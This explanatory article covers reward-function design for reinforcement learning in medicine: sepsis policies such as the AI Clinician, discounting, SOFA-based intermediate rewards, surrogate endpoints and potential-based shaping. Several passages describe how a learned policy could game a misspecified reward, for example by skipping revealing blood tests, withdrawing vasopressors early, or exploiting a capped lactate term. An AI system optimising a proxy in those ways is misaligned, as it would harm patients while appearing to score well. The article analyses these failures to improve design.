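# Turning healthcare goals into reward functions: survival, quality-adjusted life years and the avoidance of harm

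## What a reward function is and what it asks of a medical goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying to maximize a score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation. Medicine attracts researchers in this field because treatment is usually a sequence of decisions too. A doctor gives a drug, looks at how the patient responds, and adjusts the treatment. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) surveys applications that range from chronic disease and intensive care to diagnosis and hospital scheduling. In all of them, someone has to express health as a number before a program can work towards it, and the program will try to maximize that number even if it doesn't match what the person intended.

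Medical AI uses rewards both to choose treatments and to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to answer medical questions. The reward scores what happens to the patient when a program recommends a drug or a dose, and it scores a piece of text when a language model is being trained. Both uses have the same formal framework, which is easier to understand for treatment choice.

### States, actions and returns

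The usual formal description is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. In medicine, the state is a description of the patient (age, vital signs, laboratory results) and an action is anything the clinician might do. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

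*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applies reinforcement learning to sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection, using records from 19,275 intensive-care patients. The state summarises 47 features of the patient and is updated every four hours. The action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, giving 25 possible actions. The reward is zero at every step until the last, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if not. The AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis system from 2018, used the same kind of reward.

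The program tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole course of events, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward at the end counts as much as an immediate one.

In an invented example, a doctor chooses a vasopressor dose three times for a patient with a severe infection and low blood pressure. The reward is 1 at each step if blood pressure is in the normal range, plus 2 at the last step if the kidneys still work normally. A high dose corrects the pressure at once but injures the kidneys, while a low dose takes one step longer but doesn't injure them.

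| Course | r₀ | r₁ | r₂ | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.71 | 1.75 |
| Low dose | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.33 | 1.25 |

For the same patient, the low dose has the higher return with a discount factor of 0.9, and the high dose has the higher return with 0.5. If the designer overlooks the kidneys and omits that term, the high dose's return is higher by exactly 1 at any discount factor. Since real patients respond unpredictably, researchers compare policies by their average return over all the courses that might follow, and call this average the policy's value.

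### Learning and testing on old records

A program can lose a million games while learning to play chess well, but nobody can let a program learn that way on patients. One alternative is to train it in a simulator. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on simulated prostate cancer, using a model that earlier researchers had fitted to the records of 32 patients. Each month the policy gives or pauses a drug. In the simulation, it extended the average time before the cancer progressed from 29.58 months, under an existing pause-and-resume rule, to 50.35. How well this result applies to real patients depends on how accurate the simulator is.

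More often, researchers use offline learning, in which they learn the policy from past records without trying any action on a patient. To test the policy, they try to estimate from records of what doctors did how it would have performed, which is called off-policy evaluation. Most methods weight each past patient by how well the doctor's decisions match the ones the new policy would have made. The number of matching patients falls quickly as the number of successive decisions grows. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that a group of 3,855 sepsis patients was reduced to an effective sample of a few dozen.

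The alternative is to build a model of how patients respond and run the policy inside it. This gives steadier estimates, but they are often too high. In a 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues set a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95. With the 21% death rate in their records, the doctors' policy should have a value of about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50. Their model produced estimates of 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

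Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran 17,550 such evaluations on sepsis records, using three different rewards. The best-performing learning algorithm depended on the reward. Under a reward based on an early-warning score, one standard estimator rated a policy that picks doses at random above the clinicians (−3.84 against −4.39). Luo and colleagues sensibly attribute this result to an unreliable estimate rather than to any benefit of random dosing for people with sepsis.

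Better statistics may fix some of these problems, but they cannot show whether the reward is worth collecting. Every one of these methods takes the reward as given and estimates how much of it a policy would collect, so a good score can show only that the policy is good at collecting it. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, states that its model-based test scores simulated patients with the same reward function that trained the policy. If the kidney term were deleted from the invented patient's reward, a flawless evaluation on unlimited data would put the high dose at 2.71 and the low dose at 1.71. Both figures would be correct, but neither would account for the effect on the kidneys.

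Evidence for that has to come from outcomes that the reward left out, from a trial, or from clinicians who look at what the policy does. *Trajectory Inspection* describes a simple version of the last, in which clinicians read simulated courses of treatment alongside what happened to the same patients in hospital. Such evidence is needed more in offline work than elsewhere because, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out, a program that cannot safely try new actions depends very heavily on the reward its designers chose.

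### Four demands on a goal

In chess, the rules supply the reward. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup observe in *Reward the Reward Designer* that healthcare has no such natural signal, so people have to construct one. A reward function can represent a goal only if the goal meets four requirements, and "make this patient well" does not easily meet any of them.

Success must be observable soon enough for the program to learn from it. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), on chronic disease, estimates that a reward based on mortality produces about one event per hundred patient-years, while a reward for bringing the disease under control produces about one per five patient-years. Whether a patient is well in the sense the patient cares about may become clear only after the hospital has closed the file. Designers therefore use earlier signs such as blood pressure, but Gottesman and colleagues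 warned in 2018 that these may not track survival closely.

It must also be possible to credit the result to particular actions. A sepsis record can contain twenty decisions and a single outcome, and if the patient lives, the outcome alone does not show which decisions helped and which, if any, did harm. Much of a patient's health also depends on things the program does not control, such as the illness they arrived with, the nursing and the home they go back to. *medR* (2026), a method for designing clinical rewards automatically, therefore holds that a reward should cover only outcomes within the program's control. This is sound engineering, but it means the reward describes something narrower than health.

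The third demand is that the goal adds up over time. The return is a sum, so a given event has to contribute the same amount whatever came before it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what this requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible courses of events, some of them uncertain. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express those preferences if, and only if, they satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty:

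- completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good;
- transitivity: preferences do not run in circles;
- independence: mixing the same third prospect into both options does not change which is better;
- continuity: between a better and a worse prospect there is always some gamble exactly as good as a given middle one.

The fifth concerns time. Adding the same event before two different futures may change the comparison between them only by shrinking the gap by the discount factor.

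Reasonable patients can break the fifth axiom. Someone may prefer a first round of chemotherapy to comfort care, but prefer comfort care to a seventh round. The designer can fix this by including the number of earlier rounds in the state, so that a first and a seventh round become different events. This works as long as the designer knows in advance which parts of a patient's history will matter.

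A reward function puts unlike outcomes on one scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) traces this to the completeness axiom, which allows a person to be indifferent between two outcomes but not to say that they cannot be compared. So a designer who combines mental clarity and length of life in a single reward has already decided how much of one to give up for the other. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against relying on single-number rewards, in reply to researchers who hold that weighted combinations can represent a wide variety of goals.

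Doctors and patients choose between such outcomes every day, so they must be comparing them somehow, as defenders of a single number can fairly argue. But a choice made for one patient does not establish weights that hold for the next, and a reward function applies the same weights to everybody. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that the weights contain judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs, and recommends that researchers test how far their results depend on them. Health economists have gone furthest in building a common scale, with the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies time lived by a weight for the state of health. Better records would ease the difficulties of timing and credit, but they would not settle how many months of life a lost leg is worth.

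### Three ways to fail

When a learned policy turns out badly, it is important to know whether the reward left something out, whether it measured the wrong thing, or whether it was correct but the records could not show which actions earn it.

Omission is the easiest to understand. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues point out that a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death omits secondary aims such as a shorter stay or a lower cost. The invented patient above is based on a case in the 2019 guidelines by Gottesman and colleagues, in which a program rewarded only for meeting blood pressure targets might do lasting harm by giving too much vasopressor. Fixing an omission requires adding the missing term and then finding a weight for it.

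A reward can also include the right item but measure it badly. Riachi and colleagues imagine a program that orders tests as well as treatments and loses reward for bad test results. It could improve its score by not ordering the blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection, because the infection affects the reward only through those tests. Adding more terms that depend on tests the program orders would not help. The designer needs a measurement that the program cannot prevent. The example is hypothetical, and the treatment systems they reviewed did not control testing in this way.

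The third failure has already happened in research. When Gottesman and colleagues trained policies on their sepsis records in 2018, with survival as the reward, the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records held almost no comparable patients who went untreated, so an option that had rarely been tried looked better than one with a known bad record. Survival was a sensible reward, and rewording the goal would not make up for the missing data.

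*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how convincing this kind of error can look. Rhee trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 patients in a Korean stroke registry, with a reward for low disability three months later and a penalty for early deterioration. One policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). But patients with severe strokes receive different treatment and also end up more disabled, so the reward partly measured how ill patients were on arrival. Rhee then predicted both outcomes from each patient's condition at admission and based the reward only on how the actual outcomes differed from the predictions. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.291). The correction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but even the original gain was only about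 6% of the smallest change in disability that counts as clinically important.

Different difficulties matter most when training medical language models. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the reward is a score for that reply. The score may come from doctors or from a learned reward model, a second program that predicts how doctors would score the reply. Timing and credit are easy to handle because each reply quickly receives its own score. Trainers also do not have to rely on old records, since the model can write as many new replies as they want to score. But unlike a reward for survival, which records what happened to a patient, this score records a judgment of the text. It usually does not reflect what the reader did next or whether they got better.

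## Survival as the reward

Survival seems the easiest medical goal to express as a number. Hospitals record deaths reliably, and a designer who rewards only survival doesn't have to weigh one symptom against another. Most of the debate about this reward concerns sepsis, because the best-known system in the field, the AI Clinician, recommends sepsis treatments and had survival as its only goal.

### The AI Clinician

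*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy for giving intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The team built it from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. Each record covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, with the same 4-hour steps and 25 dose combinations that Gottesman and colleagues used. A clustering program used 48 variables to sort the patient's condition at each step into one of 750 states. The reward at the end of the record was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days later and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99.

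The researchers counted how often each action had led from one state to another in the Boston records. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the policy to treatments that doctors had used. They then computed the policy with the highest expected return. In the test hospitals, they estimated its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Death rates were also lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses it recommended.

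Imperial College London's press release, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, made the result sound stronger by reporting that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. But all the evidence came from old records, and no doctor had yet treated a patient on the system's advice.

The system is now eight years old, and its move to the bedside has been slow. In a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a 2023 study of whether clinicians accept AI treatment advice, used a model based on it. The Imperial team also ran the system in "shadow mode", showing off-duty intensive-care doctors batches of patient data with the names removed.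 The next planned step was to run it in real time at the bedside in four British units, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. This feasibility study, with 64 participants (patients and doctors combined), was meant to prepare for a randomised trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as not yet enrolling, while AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists its status as unknown and says its registration was last updated in February 2023.

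### What discounting does to a death

If a record ends after T steps and the patient has a probability m of dying, the expected return under this reward is

V = γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

Even a discount factor of 0.99 noticeably reduces the penalty for a later death. A 72-hour record has 18 steps, and 0.99¹⁸ is about 0.83, so the penalty for a death at the end of the record is about 83 points, compared with 100 for an immediate death. Gottesman and colleagues used a factor of 0.95 on similar records, which makes the gap much wider.

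| Record ends in death after | Cost at γ = 0.99 | Cost at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100 | 100 |
| 24 hours (6 steps) | 94 | 74 |
| 72 hours (18 steps) | 83 | 40 |

Researchers probably did not mean discounting as a judgement about death. Komorowski and colleagues explained in 2018 that they chose a discount factor of 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, notes that discount factors are used because the mathematical guarantees require them, and that they make the resulting values hard to interpret.

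The discount depends on the length of the patient's record, not on the time of death. The 90-day outcome goes on the last step of a record that covers at most 72 hours, so a patient who dies on day 5 and one who dies on day 89 both receive a penalty of 83 points if their records run to full length.

Discounting moves the expected return closer to zero as a stay gets longer. This lowers the return for patients who will probably live, whose expected return is positive, and raises it for patients who will probably die, whose expected return is negative. A policy can therefore raise its return by shortening the stays of likely survivors and prolonging the stays of patients likely to die. Suppose that one treatment takes 24 hours and 80% of patients survive, while another takes 72 hours and 83% survive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the quicker treatment has the higher return (56.5 against 55.1),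 although three more patients in every hundred die. With a factor of 0.95, the quicker treatment would have the higher return even if the slower one saved everybody (44.1 against 39.7).

Discounting also makes the AI Clinician's main result hard to interpret. Without discounting, the doctors' value of 56.9 and the AI policy's value of 84.5 would correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. With a discount factor of 0.99 and records of 14 steps, roughly the Boston average, they correspond to about 17% and less than 2%. The doctors' discounted figure is close to the actual death rate in the test hospitals, which was 16.4%. But a death rate below 2% in sepsis is not believable, which suggests that the estimate for the AI policy was too high or was based on patients with unusually short records.

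Nanayakkara proposes a reward with a plainer meaning, the probability that the patient survives their stay in intensive care. The method replaces the fixed discount factor with the patient's chance of surviving each step, given their state and treatment. If a patient's risks of death over three steps are 2%, 5% and 1%, the value is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.92, which a doctor can interpret directly and dispute.

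Nanayakkara tried this on 18,472 sepsis patients, 1,828 of whom died. With an ordinary reward of 1 for release and −1 for death, the median learned value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was above 0.75 even in the last 24 hours before a death. The new method separated survivors from non-survivors much more clearly. However, it depends on a second model that estimates the risk of death at each step, and Nanayakkara does not claim that the resulting treatment policy is better.

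### Hard cases

If two patients leave intensive care alive, and one goes back to work while the other needs a ventilator and full-time nursing for life, both earn 100 points. Under this reward, one extra survivor per hundred patients adds 2 points to the undiscounted average, whatever condition the other ninety-nine are in. A treatment that saved one more life but left ten other survivors permanently dependent would count as an improvement. *medR* uses the term "Pyrrhic victory" for a policy that achieves survival through aggressive interventions.

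Rewarding survival can favour treatment that a patient has refused. If a ventilator would raise the chance of survival, using it raises the expected return, even for a patient who has refused life support, because the reward does not include the refusal. Komorowski and colleagues dealt with a related problem by excluding patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. They counted treatment as withdrawn if the patient had received vasopressors, was off them when the record ended, and died within 24 hours of that point.

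The reward for every death is −100, whatever the circumstances. *Trajectory Inspection*, which applied its method to a replica of the AI Clinician, describes a man who collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. Twelve days after his 72-hour record ended, he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. In every simulation of the learned policy, he was alive at 90 days, although fluids and vasopressors could not treat the tumour.

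The planned bedside study avoids the problem by excluding patients who are not meant to receive full active care. This is sensible as long as someone switches the system off when a patient's wishes change during the stay.

### How long a patient has to survive

In the Boston records, 7.4% of patients died in intensive care, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days. The AI Clinician's reward was based on deaths within 90 days, and about three in five of those deaths happened after the patient had left intensive care. A reward based only on deaths in intensive care would score nearly all of those patients as successes.

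*medR* argues against penalising a program for deaths after discharge, in line with its view that a reward should cover only what the program controls. According to the paper, a program that loses points for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a bad idea, and become too cautious.

Komorowski and colleagues defend the 90-day horizon by arguing that longer-term survival is what matters to patients. They also point out that some harms of treatment appear late. Extra fluid often improves blood pressure and urine output within hours, yet it may damage the organs and reduce the chance of long-term survival. A reward based only on survival to discharge from the intensive care unit would miss some of that damage. It would also give the full reward for moving a dying patient to another ward.

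The 90-day horizon seems closer to the real goal, and the objection about control is weaker than it looks. Deaths that no dose could have prevented lower the value of every dose equally, so with enough data they would not change which dose ranks highest. With limited data, they can add a lot of noise. The shorter horizon makes learning easier by changing what the reward measures.

The available records often determine which measure of survival researchers use. The AI Clinician's researchers trained the policy on 90-day survival but tested it on survival to hospital discharge, because the test hospitals had no 90-day outcomes. Nanayakkara used survival of the intensive-care stay and excluded patients who left the unit and then died in hospital.

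Any fixed horizon also exaggerates small differences in survival near the cutoff. With a 90-day horizon, a patient who dies on day 89 counts as a complete failure and one who dies on day 91 as a complete success. An alternative is to reward the length of survival, and Feng, Shi and colleagues report in *Beyond Average Value Function in Precision Medicine* that most reinforcement learning for survival data maximises its expected value. But patients could reasonably prefer a treatment with a lower average. Suppose one treatment gives every patient 12 months, while another gives half of them 30 months and the other half 1 month. The second has the higher average (15.5 months) and the better chance of reaching two years, but the first has the better chance of reaching six months.

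Feng and colleagues study the probability of passing a threshold in conditions that come and go. Their motivating example is low mood in newly qualified doctors, where the goal might be at least four good days in every week. The chance of meeting the target every week is a product of weekly chances, but reinforcement learning needs a sum, so they take logarithms and maximise the expected total. This total is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability they want to maximise. They prove that both goals lead to the same best policy if each action has only one possible effect on the patient's next state. Real patients respond less predictably, so for them the sum is an approximation.

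### One outcome for many decisions

The AI Clinician's algorithm passes credit for the final outcome backwards through the states to the start of the record. A state gets a high value if most patients in it survive, and an action gets a high value if it tends to lead to such states.

How well this works depends on how well the states describe the patients. Suppose too much fluid in the first few hours damages the lungs two days later. If the state recorded just after the fluid is the same whether or not the damage is coming, the algorithm will attribute the damage to whatever the doctors were doing when the lungs failed.

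Comparing whole courses of treatment avoids relying on the states, but there are far too many courses for the data to cover. With 25 actions to choose from at each of 14 steps, there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ sequences, and the Boston data contain only 17,083 admissions. Few patients had treatment that matched Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy throughout, and those who did were unusual, with records averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 of the 3,855 patients.

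Gottesman and colleagues contrast this with diabetes, where a program can receive a reward at every step for keeping blood glucose in range. For sepsis, many researchers add rewards during treatment when organ-failure scores improve.

### Faults in the records

Even with unlimited and perfectly accurate records, the discounting problem would remain and every survivor would still earn the same reward, because these are faults of the reward itself. Most of the problems critics found in the AI Clinician would disappear, because they come from the data.

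Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original paper's results, a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the test of a no-drug policy effectively uses only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same effect and gave the same explanation. Komorowski and colleagues add that their own policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so it cannot have scored higher by withholding drugs. That is a fair point, but if a test can rank withholding both drugs above the doctors' treatment, it is weak evidence for any other policy it ranks above the doctors.

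The finding that patients did best when their doctors agreed with the system has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, plotted death rates against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. For their learned policy, deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. They got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave any treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will appear to agree more closely with doctors when patients survive.

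Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version advised no treatment. They blame the survival reward, which gives no credit for restoring blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object that Jeter's team used a different model and hand-picked a single patient. They also cite trials in which aiming for better short-term readings led to worse survival.

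Komorowski and colleagues have the better argument about which goal to choose. If restoring blood pressure saves lives, a survival reward already gives credit for it, and a program with unlimited data would learn how much it helps. But Jeter and colleagues are right that a few thousand records may not be enough to learn this from deaths alone.

Small samples also caused trouble in a case described in *Trajectory Inspection*, which follows a woman who was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in her state 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. In the training data, all six patients in that state who received the recommended treatment survived, as did 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment. If the two treatments were equally good, there would still be about a 60% chance of all six patients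 surviving, so the data provide almost no evidence that the aggressive treatment is better.

Komorowski and colleagues defended the policy's safety by noting that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The concern is the other 237 states, where doctors rarely chose it. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, *Trajectory Inspection* found that the recommendation rested on an average of 6.4 observations. Doctors most often gave no vasopressor in 99 of those states, but the policy recommended one in 87.

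Another fault comes from how researchers attach the reward to the record. Many patients were still in intensive care when their record stopped, but the data show them moving straight to survival or death, so a model trained on such records predicts stays that end too early. Komorowski and colleagues had checked their model by comparing average lengths of stay, which matched closely (14.51 steps simulated, 14.42 real). *Trajectory Inspection* shows that the simulations still had far more very short stays. It also reports that 52.8% of simulated survivors left while still on a vasopressor, against 4.9% in the training data. Doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch them before discharge.

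The 4-hour steps cause timing errors. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and return to normal within one step. Jeter and colleagues point out that the summary of that step may show a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor, and a program could learn that giving vasopressors to such patients is good treatment. Komorowski and colleagues accept that 4 hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise with the available data.

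*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested the general problem in a simple navigation task and a diabetes simulator. Policies trained on data in fixed time steps performed significantly worse when run in simulation. One proposed cause is that regrouping the data creates sequences of events that never happened. Standard off-policy evaluation could miss the drop in performance. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* warns that these falsely good results could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too soon.

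Shorter steps may help. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) reports the best and most stable results with steps of 1 or 2 hours, though the pattern varied with the training set-up. But shorter steps mean more decisions for each outcome, and they change the reward unless the designer adjusts the discount factor. With 1-hour steps and a factor of 0.99, the penalty for a death at 72 hours is 48 points instead of 83. Keeping the original penalty would take a factor of about 0.9975.

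## Organ-failure scores and other early signs as rewards

Many designers add intermediate rewards, given during treatment when the patient's condition improves. These make it easier to work out how much each decision contributed to the final outcome. In sepsis, designers usually start from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which gives the lungs, blood, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys 0 to 4 points each. The total ranges from 0, which means normal function, to 24, the worst possible score.

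The best-known example grew out of a policy that had no such rewards. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, used the records of 17,898 patients with a reward of 15 for survival and −15 for death. They concluded that rewards at the end alone were too sparse, and suggested adding one based on blood tests. Later the same year, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, kept the final reward and added this one at every 4-hour step:

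r = C₀ · 1[SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] + C₁ (SOFA′ − SOFA) + C₂ tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

A prime (′) marks a value at the end of the step. The first term applies only if the SOFA score has not changed and is above zero, and with C₀ = −0.025 it is a small penalty for failing to improve. The second term, with C₁ = −0.125, penalises a rise in the score and rewards a fall. The third term concerns lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so with C₂ = −2 a change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points in one step. Raghu and colleagues added this cap because a few changes in lactate were far larger than average, and they did not want the intermediate rewards to outweigh survival.

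| Change over one step | Reward |
|---|---|
| SOFA stays at 2 | −0.025 |
| SOFA stays at 20 | −0.025 |
| SOFA rises from 10 to 12 | −0.25 |
| SOFA falls from 12 to 10 | +0.25 |
| Lactate rises by 1 mmol/L | −1.52 |
| Lactate falls by 5 mmol/L | +2.00 |

Lactate affects this reward much more than organ failure does. A rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward about as much as a 12-point rise in the SOFA score, which would be catastrophic for the patient. Raghu and colleagues also describe the reward as penalising high SOFA scores, and *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), which reuses the formula, repeats the description. But the formula depends only on how the score changes, so the penalty is the same for a patient who stays at 20 as for one who stays at 2.

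### Less treatment for the sickest

For patients with SOFA scores up to 15, the new policy prescribed vasopressors about as sparingly as doctors did. Above 15, its prescriptions differed from the doctors', and Riachi and colleagues report that it recommended lower doses of both fluids and vasopressors for severely ill patients. Raghu and colleagues thought this was probably because they had very few records of such patients, and they advised against relying on the policy in these cases.

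Gottesman and colleagues, whose own policies did the same, blamed the lack of untreated patients among the severe cases. The two explanations are compatible but lead to different remedies. Another thousand severe cases would help if the only problem were a shortage of them, but if all those patients were treated aggressively, the program would still learn nothing about withholding treatment.

Riachi and colleagues also attribute to Gottesman's team the point that penalties for high SOFA scores make aggressive treatment look worse than it is. These penalties cannot be the main cause of undertreatment, because Gottesman and colleagues used a reward with no SOFA terms and their policies still undertreated the sickest patients.

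The SOFA score could still push a policy in the same direction, because part of it depends on the treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also builds its sepsis reward from SOFA, notes that doctors score the circulation by the dose of vasopressor. Under the usual rules, a patient with normal blood pressure on a substantial dose of norepinephrine gets 4 points, while a patient with low blood pressure and no drug gets 1. A program that stops the drug too early can therefore lower the score by 3 points at once and gain a reward of 0.375 under Raghu's formula. The lactate term offers some protection, since a rise of 1 mmol/L would reduce the reward by four times that amount, but only if lactate rises soon enough for the program to connect it with the decision.

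In later work, Raghu's team kept a similar reward but limited how far the policy could depart from what doctors did. This limit deals with the missing data more directly than any change to the reward could.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Intermediate rewards can also change which policy is best. In an invented example, a program loses one point for every SOFA point at every step, and receives 15 at the end for survival or −15 for death, with no discounting. The same patient could follow either of two courses:

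| Course | Penalties along the way | Final reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies after 3 steps at SOFA 15 | −45 | −15 | −60 |
| Survives after 18 steps at SOFA 8 | −144 | +15 | −129 |

The early death has the higher return because it stops the penalties. In this example, survival would have the higher return if the penalty were less than about 0.3 per SOFA point. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also penalises the level of the score at every step, but by 0.1 per point, with a final reward of 25 or −25. On those two parts of its reward alone, the survivor's return would be 10.6 and that of the patient who dies would be −29.5.

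Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that avoids the problem whatever its size. The designer chooses any function of the patient's state, called a potential and written Φ (phi). It could be the SOFA score with a minus sign, so that healthier states have a higher potential. The program then receives this extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

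F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a course of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, as in any telescoping sum. If the designer sets the potential to zero once the patient has died or left, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The patient was in state s₀ before the program acted, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. If the invented patient starts with a SOFA score of 12, both courses gain 12 points. Their returns become −3 for death and 27 for survival, the same 30-point difference as with the final rewards alone.

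Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this is the only kind of change that is always safe, apart from rescaling the whole reward. Any other addition may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about how actions affect states.

A good potential speeds up learning. Riachi and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the patient's risk of death as the potential, so that the program gets a signal as soon as the risk falls instead of weeks later. A potential cannot correct a final reward that leaves out something important or supply data on treatments that no patient received.

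Raghu's formula does not have the safe form, as Riachi and colleagues note. The SOFA-change term comes close, since without discounting its sum depends only on the first and last scores. The lactate term fails because of the cap. The program receives 1.99 points if lactate falls by 3 mmol/L in one step, but 5.55 if it falls by the same amount in six equal steps. A patient whose lactate rises by 3 in one step and then falls back in six equal steps adds about 3.6 points, nearly a quarter of the reward for survival. Raghu and colleagues do not report a policy that exploited this, and few doctors would notice the possibility from reading the formula.

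### When a better reading meant more deaths

An intermediate reward that lacks the potential form makes the early sign part of the goal. This is reasonable only if treatments that improve the sign also improve the outcome. Medical researchers call such a sign a surrogate endpoint, and they have known for decades that a plausible surrogate can mislead.

The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress, then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to one of two drugs (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743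 on placebo (3.5%).

A program rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have treated the drugs as a success. The extra beats predicted death, but that did not show what would happen when a drug removed them. If the designer had used the beats only as a shaping potential, alongside a final reward for survival, the early gain from the drugs would have cancelled out. With enough data, the program would still have learned to withhold the drugs.

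### Vasopressin in septic shock

The OVISS study mixed early signs with survival in a single reward. Doctors treating septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, normally start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. Trials have not established when to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a program to decide every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. Its reward was a weighted combination of death in hospital, blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, SOFA score and changes in lactate.

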